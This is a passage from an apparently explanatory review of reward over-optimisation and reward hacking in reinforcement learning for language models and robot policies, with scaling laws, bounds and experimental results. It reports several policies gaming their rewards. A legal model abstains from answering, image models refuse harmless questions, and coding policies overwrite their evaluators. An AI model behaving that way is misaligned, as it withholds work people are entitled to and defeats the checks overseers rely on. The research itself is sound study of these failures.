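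Both formulas are fitted to data rather than derived. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for the first steps of training. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the learned score, which kept rising past the peak.

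### What moves the peak

A larger reward model moves the peak outwards and upwards. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b fell as the model grew. Because the ratio a/b is in an exponent, a modest fall in b makes a large difference. If b fell by a quarter and a/b rose from 3 to 4, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 55 nats to one of 403, and the gold score at the peak would double. (These values are only an illustration.)

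More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a held-out loss of 0.693. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, four passes over the same set gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Stiennon and colleagues found similarly slow progress with human labels, where doubling the number of comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate and doubling the model's size made it about 1.8 points more accurate.

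The formula for reinforcement learning predicts a further gain if people label new comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues assume that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round add up. Under these assumptions, splitting a run of length d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. The second round adds 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d. When Wolf and colleagues ran the experiment, gains also shrank after the third round, but their reward models improved from round to round, contrary to the assumption that a and b stay the same.

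Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes and found that size had little effect on over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores.

Policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold score whenever they were at the same distance from the base policy. A stronger penalty only made training settle closer to the base policy, so its effect on true reward was like that of stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

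The decline almost disappeared in a more recent experiment with a KL penalty. Wang, Du and colleagues (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. In one run, the gold score peaked at step 370, then stayed flat while the learned reward kept rising. Across all the main runs, the final gold score was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues credit the KL penalty for these small losses. In an exploratory run with a fifth of the usual penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067, compared with at most 0.007 under stronger penalties. This evidence is thin, because losses under the usual penalty were as large as 0.10.

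They also report that 41% to 66% of the final gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold score, depending on the pairing of policy and reward model. This doesn't prove that the policy exploited anything, because in the normal model with a correlation of 0.6, 40% of the gain is unmatched from the start. But the normal model can't explain why the unmatched share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600 in the run that peaked at step 370.

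### A law for data and divergence

Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026 from a simplified model. There is a large universe of possible answers, each with an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. The designer has M comparisons, and the policy may diverge from the base policy by at most K nats. However the designer uses the comparisons, the average gain in gold reward over the base policy then satisfies

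$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The limit on the gain depends only on the smaller of the divergence and the logarithm. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, the logarithm is 9.9. A policy at a divergence of 4 nats can therefore gain at most 2.8 standard deviations, however much data is added. At 20 nats the logarithm is the smaller quantity, so the limit is 4.5 standard deviations and further optimisation would not raise it.

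The proof establishes the two limits separately. For divergence, it uses a standard inequality from information theory: under a policy at divergence K, the average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the base policy's average of e^f. Let f be t times an answer's gold reward above the mean, where t is any positive number. The base policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t gives

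$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit on data comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt, and the best of N independent normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean. (The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing.)

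Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits. They take √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and ranks the answers completely. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable answers at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This keeps the divergence within K, and for large budgets the gain approaches the same formula with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). That logarithm is about half as large, so the gain is within a factor of √2 of the limit. The result also holds with noisy labels for large M if the policy ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won.

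The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned rewards with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fitted to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers from a chat model. They optimised either by best-of-n or by applying the exponential reweighting formula to the same answers. They then recorded the highest average gold score reached at any strength of optimisation. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in this peak score. When simulated noise changed a third of the labels, the line explained 95% to 96%.

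These fits are convincing evidence that gains grow very slowly with data. For the smallest reward model with clean labels, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. The evidence for the exact form is weaker, because a line in log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models with clean labels, however, statistical tests favoured √(log M). Each line also had a free intercept, so the fits test the shape of the law but not its constants. The experiments didn't train a policy, and the gold rewards for individual prompts weren't exactly normally distributed.

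### What 30 times more data buys

If we ignore the constants and set p = 1, the gain in true reward from M comparisons is proportional to √(log M). √(log M) is 3.03 for 10,000 comparisons and 3.55 for 300,000, so using 30 times as much data increases the gain by 17%. Another 30-fold increase, to 9 million comparisons, would add 13%. Doubling the gain from 10,000 comparisons would take 10¹⁶ comparisons.

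The increase is larger if few of the compared answers are relevant to each prompt. At p = 0.01, going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by 32%. The law also assumes that a comparison gives no information about other answers, while a neural network generalises from one answer to similar ones. New data that corrects a specific error, such as a preference for long answers, could therefore help far more than the formula predicts. The test used random pairs from one policy, and the law does not cover better ways of choosing comparisons.

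### When to stop

The law implies that the divergence budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Multiplying the data by 30 adds log 30, or 3.4 nats, to the budget regardless of p. For best-of-n, about 30 times as many samples are then worth drawing. The total budget is less certain because its upper and lower limits differ. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, it is between 5 and 10 nats.

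The theory predicts that the expected true reward plateaus beyond the budget. Its learned reward is the best possible estimate from the data and assigns the average reward to every answer outside the comparisons, so optimising it harder can't reduce the expected true reward. A fitted network may instead give high scores to poor answers outside the comparisons. The law therefore shows roughly where the gains end, but not how far the true reward may fall after that.

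The law also can't serve as a literal limit for reinforcement learning. Wolf and colleagues fitted their first reward to 1,000 comparisons, which puts the law's limit at 7.6 nats, yet the true score stayed positive until the policy had moved about 200 nats from the base policy. Reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward.

The safest way to choose a stopping point is to measure quality during training with something other than the learned reward. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system for shared computing clusters that stops a run when its score on a held-out evaluation drops a set number of times in a row, then keeps the best saved version of the policy. Stopping every run at the same fixed point would be simpler but would cut off runs that were still improving. The method depends on the evaluation catching errors that the learned reward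 misses.

For best-of-n, a single round of measurement can be enough. Khalaf and colleagues score a sample of the base policy's answers with both rewards and calculate the n at which true reward peaks. To see how this works, rank the answers by learned score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and suppose that an answer at position u has a true reward of u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises with the learned score over the bottom 95% of answers and falls to zero at the very top. For the best of n answers, the average of u^k is n/(n + k), so the average true reward is

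$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}$$

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.82 for the best of 10 and 0.09 for the best of 1,000. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at exactly n = 10. The method does the same calculation numerically with measured scores.

### Other shapes of curve

A rise followed by a fall is common in these experiments, but an imperfect reward doesn't have to produce one. Wahi gives the example of a learned reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so stronger selection never does harm.

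In best-of-n, the effect of sampling more answers depends on how true reward changes from the answers with the lowest learned scores to those with the highest. If true reward rises throughout, a larger n always helps, and if it falls throughout, a larger n always hurts. If it falls only among the highest-scoring answers, the true reward of the selected answer shows the familiar rise and then fall as n grows. If only the highest-scoring answers are better than the rest, a small n can do harm and a large n can help. Khalaf and colleagues also trained small reward models on noisy labels from a larger one. When such a model disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was to use the base policy unchanged.

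Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, but their proof also requires true reward to change direction no more than once as the learned score rises. Adding u^10,000 to the example above breaks this condition by making the very highest-scoring answers good again. The average true reward is then 0.49 for one answer, 0.82 for the best of 10, 0.18 for the best of 1,000 and 0.91 for the best of 100,000. A fall in true reward is therefore good evidence that a peak has passed, but it doesn't rule out a later, higher peak.

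The same peak appears with direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which use no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three such methods on Reddit summaries, using policies with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Summary quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the base policy. When divergence was weakly limited, the best version often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted them about equally well.

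One explanation, from Rafailov and colleagues, is that these methods depend only on the relative probabilities of the answers in each comparison. Suppose the base policy gives two answers equal probability, and the data contain two comparisons between them, with each answer preferred once. A policy that gives each answer 50% fits these data perfectly, but so does one that gives each 1% and puts the other 98% on a third answer that appears in no comparison. In a small artificial environment, all three methods moved probability to sequences outside the data.

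The smallest policies over-optimised most, unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where policy size made little difference. The results may differ because the policy here also serves as the reward model, and larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

### What a gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments capture the mismatch between the learned reward and the labels but, by design, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. This kind of labelling error can't occur with a gold model, because its scores define which answers are good.

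The gold model and the learned reward are both neural networks, often of similar design, so they may share errors. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, which looks like a real improvement in the experiment. The curves could therefore show less over-optimisation than human judges would find. Still, Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human judges, so the basic pattern isn't an artefact of the gold model.

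A policy's behaviour can also change greatly while its average gold score stays stable. Wang and colleagues tested their policies on 300 factual questions, separately from the prompts used for the gold curves. When the policy and the reward model both came from the Llama family, the policy answered 35% of the questions correctly before training and 2% after. It had learned to explain how to look up the answer, and left 98% of the questions unanswered.

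### Starting from a competent policy

All these curves start from a policy that can already do the task reasonably well. Gao and colleagues first trained theirs to imitate human-written answers, and Aouad and colleagues sampled from a finished chat model. In the summary experiment, people preferred the summary from a model trained only by imitation over the human-written one 43% of the time. A policy with a gold score of 0 therefore has ordinary competence, unlike a robot with a success rate of 0, which never does the task.

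The early part of training is much easier for a language model because good answers are already common among the policy's samples, and the learned reward only has to pick them out. The preference comparisons usually come from the base policy or one like it, so the reward is most accurate where training begins. A robot that learns from scratch fails almost every time at first, and its reward has to guide it through many kinds of failure before it succeeds.

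A competent base policy also makes early stopping and KL penalties useful, because both keep the policy close to behaviour that was already acceptable. The Franka arm started with a policy that failed, and a KL penalty would have kept it close to that policy.

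## Language models whose reward barely tracks correctness

The learned rewards in the gold-model experiments were useful at first and misleading later, but other rewards are almost uncorrelated with correctness from the start. A near-zero correlation doesn't predict whether training will raise or lower accuracy. Training on one such reward destroyed a model's accuracy, while training on another raised a different model's accuracy by 21 percentage points.

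### A reward for sounding like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward, and did not depend on whether the response was correct. It added the numbers of citations, legal terms and words in each response, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, after converting each number to standard deviations above or below the untrained model's average.

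The questions came from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, and the prompt included an instruction to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Training used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training ran for 476 steps, with eight responses scored for each of four questions per step, or about 15,000 responses in all.

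The average reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also recorded a true reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, which stayed close to zero throughout. The rolling correlation between the two rewards hovered around zero and ended at −0.02. On 320 held-out questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
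| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered at all | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy on the questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

There was no sign of the early improvement that Gao and colleagues saw. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

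The near-zero correlation makes the reward look more harmless than it was, because the true reward gives a missing answer 0 instead of penalising it like a wrong one. Suppose that half of the responses are long and give no answer, while the other half are short and give an answer that is right 55% of the time. The short responses then have an average true reward of 0.1 and the long ones 0, so the correlation between length and true reward is only −0.07. If missing answers are scored as wrong, the correlation is −0.62.

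### Why the answers disappeared

In one example, the untrained model gave the correct two-word response, "Answer: Yes". After training, it wrote 203 words about the contract clause and never answered. The response contained no citations and none of the listed legal terms, so its higher reward came entirely from its length.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention. The final answer earns no reward, so the model loses none by leaving it out. They prove that a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy with the same style, and more than a policy that sometimes gives short answers. But a long essay that ends with an answer earns just as much as the same essay without one. The proof therefore shows that the reward permits abstention, but doesn't explain why the model ended up abstaining.

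The length limit is a likely cause. The model could write at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 over the second half of training. Because the answer had to come last, a response that reached the limit was cut off before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of tokens. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle this. They trained only one model, with one random seed.

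They suggest putting the answer first, capping the reward for length and penalising missing answers, but tested none of these. A bonus for correctness would have to be more than 2 for a correct short answer to compete, because a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 and a typical response from late in training scores about 1.0. Checking the format of citations would not have helped, since all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's responses passed such a check.

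### Taking the reward within reach

The legal reward gave no credit for correctness, but even when correctness is highly rewarded, a policy can learn to produce answers that look good instead of answers that are correct. What it learns depends on which kinds of reward its own samples receive.

Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for neat formatting, and the policy solves a hard question once in 1,000 attempts. A group of eight responses then has a 0.8% chance of containing a correct answer, but it will usually contain both neat and untidy ones. GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight responses are neat and none is correct, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.05. The neat responses get an advantage of +1 and the others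 −1, the same as if four had been correct and four wrong. Formatting therefore determines almost the whole update on this question, despite its small bonus.

This can happen even if the policy doesn't prefer style to correctness, because training reinforces whatever separates the higher-reward samples from the rest, and on hard questions that is often something superficial. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of flawed automatic rewards, reports a similar pattern in programming tasks where the policy could overwrite its own evaluator. Early attempts at cheating failed and the policy backed off, but cheating later returned, most readily when reward for honest solutions was scarce.

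### Image models that learned to refuse

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-VL, which takes both images and text, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The models had 2 to 32 billion parameters. All the training rewards for this task were hand-written. The simplest depended only on the question's risk label and whether the response contained a refusal phrase such as "I cannot", not on the image or the rest of the response.

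This reward gave 3 points for refusing a risky question and −3 for answering one. It gave −1.5 for refusing a harmless question and 1.5 for answering one. A model that can't tell whether a question is risky therefore earns more by refusing whenever the chance that it is risky is above one in three. About 36% of the training questions were risky, so refusing everything earned 0.12 points on average and answering everything earned −0.12.

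Adjustments for length made the problem worse. The reward deducted 0.01 points per word and added 0.1 for replies of more than five words. A 100-word answer to a harmless question therefore earned 0.6 points, while any six-word reply without a refusal phrase, even nonsense, earned 1.54.

Yao and colleagues used a much larger model as a judge to identify responses that exploited the reward, for example by refusing needlessly or ignoring the question. They also tried two more detailed rewards. One added points for using the same words as a reference answer, and the other added further points for naming objects in the image, with a penalty for words found in neither source. The table shows the share of responses that the judge classed as reward hacking:

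| Model size (parameters) | Refusal reward | With reference answer | With reference answer and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models exploited the refusal reward less, but the judge still scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses lower than those from before reinforcement learning. Adding the reference answer to the reward reduced this to 26.4%. For borderline questions, the refusal reward gave 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering. When training and testing included these questions, the smallest model's hacking rate rose to 48.1%.

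Rewarding the model for naming objects made the results slightly worse at every size, probably because listing objects is easier than using them to answer the question. On a separate chart task, Yao and colleagues had a model judge whether each response was grounded in the image, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different tasks. When the reward on the chart task covered only format, it rose 4.7-fold while accuracy rose 1.1-fold.

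Yao and colleagues argue that training created new failures, because hacking was often more common among responses whose reward had risen. That isn't conclusive, since the earlier response to the same question might also have failed. The direct comparison with earlier responses is stronger evidence, but the judge belongs to the same model family as the policies, and nobody checked its verdicts with a large-scale human evaluation.

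### Random rewards that raise mathematics scores

Random rewards have no correlation with correctness, yet training on them can improve test results. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, using GRPO with several rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| Response that earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
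|---|---|
| Gives the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Wins a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Puts its answer in a box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards, though correct rewards could still help them. The Qwen model's gains were also much smaller on AIME 2025, a harder test written after the model's training cutoff. Rewards other than the correct one changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

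A coin-flip reward is unrelated to correctness, and subtracting the group's average makes the expected push on any response zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a word's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A word with a probability of 90% can then fall to 72% but can rise to 100%, because its upper limit of 108% never applies. A word with a probability of 1% can move only between 0.8% and 1.2%. Random pushes therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most often. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the consistent gain disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

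Qwen2.5-Math wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, even though it couldn't run the code. Of those responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, which accounts for nearly half of the actual gain. Without this training, making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15.0 points. Doing the same with Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its score by 21.6 points, so strengthening a habit helps only if the habit makes that model more accurate.

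*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen model's results to benchmark problems in its training data. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and also argues that training with spurious rewards activates memorised answers.

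Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the models' scores before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than standard evaluations did. Better prompts and answer parsing could therefore produce some of the improvement without training. Consistent with this, Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the untrained model's score. They write in their revised abstract that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

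But neither contamination nor clipping seems to fully explain the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that predictability alone doesn't improve them. It proposes that stronger models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that proposal on synthetic arithmetic problems. They used two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general training and the other from shortly after the start of a more specialised stage. In each comparison, both versions trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from better samples. When the earlier version wrote the responses, it gained 0.6 percentage points on average and the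 later version gained 4.5. When the later version wrote them, the earlier version gained 2.9 points and the later version gained 13.7. The outcome therefore depends on what the model can already nearly do, which Mao and colleagues call reachability.

Their most dramatic result, a rise from 13.5% to 80.0% in one run of the later version, was the best of 16 runs whose average gain was 4.5 points. Picking out that run requires a test of correctness, which the random reward doesn't provide.

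The random reward and the legal reward had roughly the same correlation with correctness, but they differed in what else they correlated with. A coin flip is unrelated to any feature of a response, so under the random reward, the training algorithm and the model's existing tendencies determined how the policy changed. The legal reward was closely tied to length, which the model could easily increase, so it consistently pushed the policy in a harmful direction, toward longer responses.

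### How much error a verifier can make

Many language models now train on pass/fail verdicts from a verifier, such as a program that compares the final answer with a key. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training still improves accuracy as long as J is above zero, where J is the pass rate of correct answers (the true-positive rate, TPR) minus that of wrong ones (the false-positive rate, FPR). The reason is that GRPO's average advantage for correct answers exceeds that for wrong answers by

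$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Suppose a policy answers 20% of questions correctly, and the verifier passes 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so J is 0.3. The overall pass rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46%, which makes σ about 0.50. Correct answers get an average advantage of 0.48 and wrong ones −0.12, so training favours correct answers, even though 70% of the responses that pass are wrong. With a perfect verifier, the gap would be 2.5 instead of 0.6, so learning would start about four times as fast. If the two pass rates were reversed, the gap would be −0.6 and training would make the policy worse.

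Models can learn from rewards with a surprising amount of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verdicts reversed on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. With half the verdicts reversed, where J is zero, it learned nothing.

However, J doesn't fully predict how training will turn out. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of verdicts reversed, although J was 0.4. The type of error also matters within a fixed training budget. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' programming model finished at 16.0% accuracy when most errors were rejections of correct programs and at 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones, compared with 20.8% without errors. Random rewards have a J of zero, so the analysis predicts no systematic change, but Qwen's gains show that a model's existing habits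 can cause one anyway.

The legal reward is also at the threshold, in the sense that right and wrong answers written in the same style earn the same score. At the threshold, no consistent change is expected in the balance between right and wrong answers, and Sahoo and Shenk's results don't contradict this. Accuracy on the questions answered rose on the large test set and fell on the small one, but the trained model answered only about 35 questions on the first and 5 on the second. Almost all the damage came from questions the model no longer answered, which a comparison of right and wrong answers leaves out.

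The condition is most misleading when the policy can produce false positives at will. Gupta and Joshi summarise arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which final accuracy was 0.6% with a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When the verifier instead wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, presumably because solving the problem gave a higher expected reward. The harm depended on how much a trigger raised the expected reward and how often the policy used it before training.

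Real verifiers can be flawed without providing such an easy trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Close to half of the reward that leaked through these tests went to programs with real bugs. However, the share of false positives didn't grow during training, which is what the analysis predicts when J is positive.

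A verifier's J can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no answer key and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. If it accepted 90% of correct answers from both models, its J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. They therefore recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses, at the start and end of training.

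## General-purpose reward models on real robots

Real robot tasks rarely have an equivalent of the answer key that a program can use to check mathematics. Someone has to watch and label each attempt, or write detection rules for each new task. General-purpose reward models are meant to replace both by using one model to score many robots on many tasks. Recent hardware experiments compare policies trained with rewards from several such models, and in some cases with human labels too.

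### From a video and an instruction to a score

Most of these reward models start from a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. An image encoder turns each video frame into lists of numbers, which the model processes together with an instruction such as "pull the drawer out". The simplest approach is to ask an existing model whether the robot succeeded and use its answer as the reward.

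In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to grade whole attempts from 1 to 5. A grade of 1 means that nothing relevant to the instruction changed, 3 means good progress but a major requirement missed, and 5 means that the final scene meets every requirement. The policy receives its grade at the end of the attempt.

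*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduces Robometer, a reward model that scores every frame. For each one, it estimates task progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the robot has finished. Scoring every frame gives the policy feedback sooner, but it also gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake.

### Accuracy and success after training

Lee and colleagues first tested whether more accurate grades produce better policies in Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks where the simulator supplies the correct grade. They trained a vision-language model to predict these grades and saved versions of it at several points in training. They measured each version's average error on held-out attempts. If attempts that deserve 5, 2 and 1 get 4, 2 and 3, for example, the average error is 1. They then used each version's grades to train policies in three tasks.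 The correlation between a version's accuracy and the performance of its policies was 0.83.

The relationship is strong, but all the rewards were versions of one model, so they probably differed more in the amount of error than in the kind. The result is weaker evidence about rewards with different kinds of error, and in other experiments accurate rewards have trained poor policies. The form of the reward also mattered. Policies learned almost as quickly from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a learned pass/fail verdict.

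The hardware test used a WidowX arm on two tasks that were new to the policy and the reward models, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and pulling out a drawer. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, or at least 85 attempts. In a separate run for comparison, a person labelled each attempt as a success or a failure.

| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 5% | 10% |
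| Human labels | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data to estimate progress. Its average error on Lee and colleagues' benchmark was 0.91 grades, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward 8B. On the monkey task, the robot succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts with Gemini's rewards, 10 of 20 with RoboReward's and 15 of 20 with human labels. A difference of about a quarter of a grade in average error therefore accompanied a difference of 40 percentage points in success rate. With so few attempts, the gap between RoboReward and human labels could be chance, but the gap between RoboReward and Gemini is hard to explain that way.

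Gemini scored some failures too high and some successes too low. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. It also gave a 5 when the arm was still holding the monkey above the towel. As in the cup example, the policy gets no extra reward for letting go if hovering already earns the top score. When Lee and colleagues asked Gemini to describe the video of the closed drawer, it identified the objects correctly but described a grasp and a pull that the video does not show.

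The monkey result shows that the policy learned very little from Gemini's grades. Lee and colleagues don't report how those grades changed during training, so we can't tell whether they rose while the policy kept failing.

The training method may also have limited over-optimisation. The base policy generates movements by gradually refining random noise. Lee and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a second network to choose the noise, so the arm could only select among movements that the base policy could already produce. The Franka arm in the 2023 experiment learned from scratch and had much more freedom to exploit its reward.

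Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, compared rewards under more controlled conditions. They trained policies inside a learned simulator, a network that generates the video that a sequence of arm movements would produce. The base policy succeeded in 43.4% of attempts across 40 simulated tasks. With the same simulator and training algorithm, success changed as follows:

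| Reward | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Classifier fitted to 10 demonstrations per group of 10 tasks | 31.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, with no extra training | 49.4% |
| Robometer | 50.6% |

The classifier made the policy worse than it was before training. All the classifier's demonstrations were successful, and its negative examples were either early segments of those demonstrations or segments from other tasks. Wang and colleagues think it had learned what expert videos look like and misjudged the imperfect ones from the simulator. Robometer had an advantage here because its training data covered the test tasks.

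They also found an easy way to remove some false positives. Whenever Qwen3-VL marked an attempt as a success, they replayed the robot's movements in the simulator with fresh random noise and discarded the attempt if the second video looked like a failure. This raised success from 49.4% to 52.3%. The check mainly catches the simulator's errors, since a reward model that always accepts a certain kind of failure would accept it twice. Training inside a learned simulator, with Qwen3-VL as the reward and the same check, raised a real robot arm's average success on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%.

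### Turning successful videos into failures

A reward model needs examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these videos in two ways. The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, the same video shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on "clean the pot on the stove". One language model describes the video and plans a harder or different command for each grade from 1 to 4, and a second model writes the commands. The first model then checks the results and rejects inconsistent ones. The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short, so the robot appears to stop before finishing.

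Lee and colleagues combined these examples with 7,337 real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people at several sites score robot policies. They then measured how much each kind of data reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's average error:

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL as released) | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Successful demonstrations and RoboArena | 1.45 | 0.80 |
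| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus shortened videos | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning without the artificial failures made the model less accurate overall, probably because every demonstration had a grade of 5 and the model learned to give high grades to anything that resembled a demonstration.

The improvement from artificial failures is less impressive than the middle column suggests, because the same process produced most of the benchmark's failures, although people checked their grades. The RoboArena column is a better test of real failures, and artificial failures made no difference in that column. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboArena covers only one type of robot, so its failures alone did not prepare the model for the rest of the benchmark.

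### Training on comparisons and failed attempts

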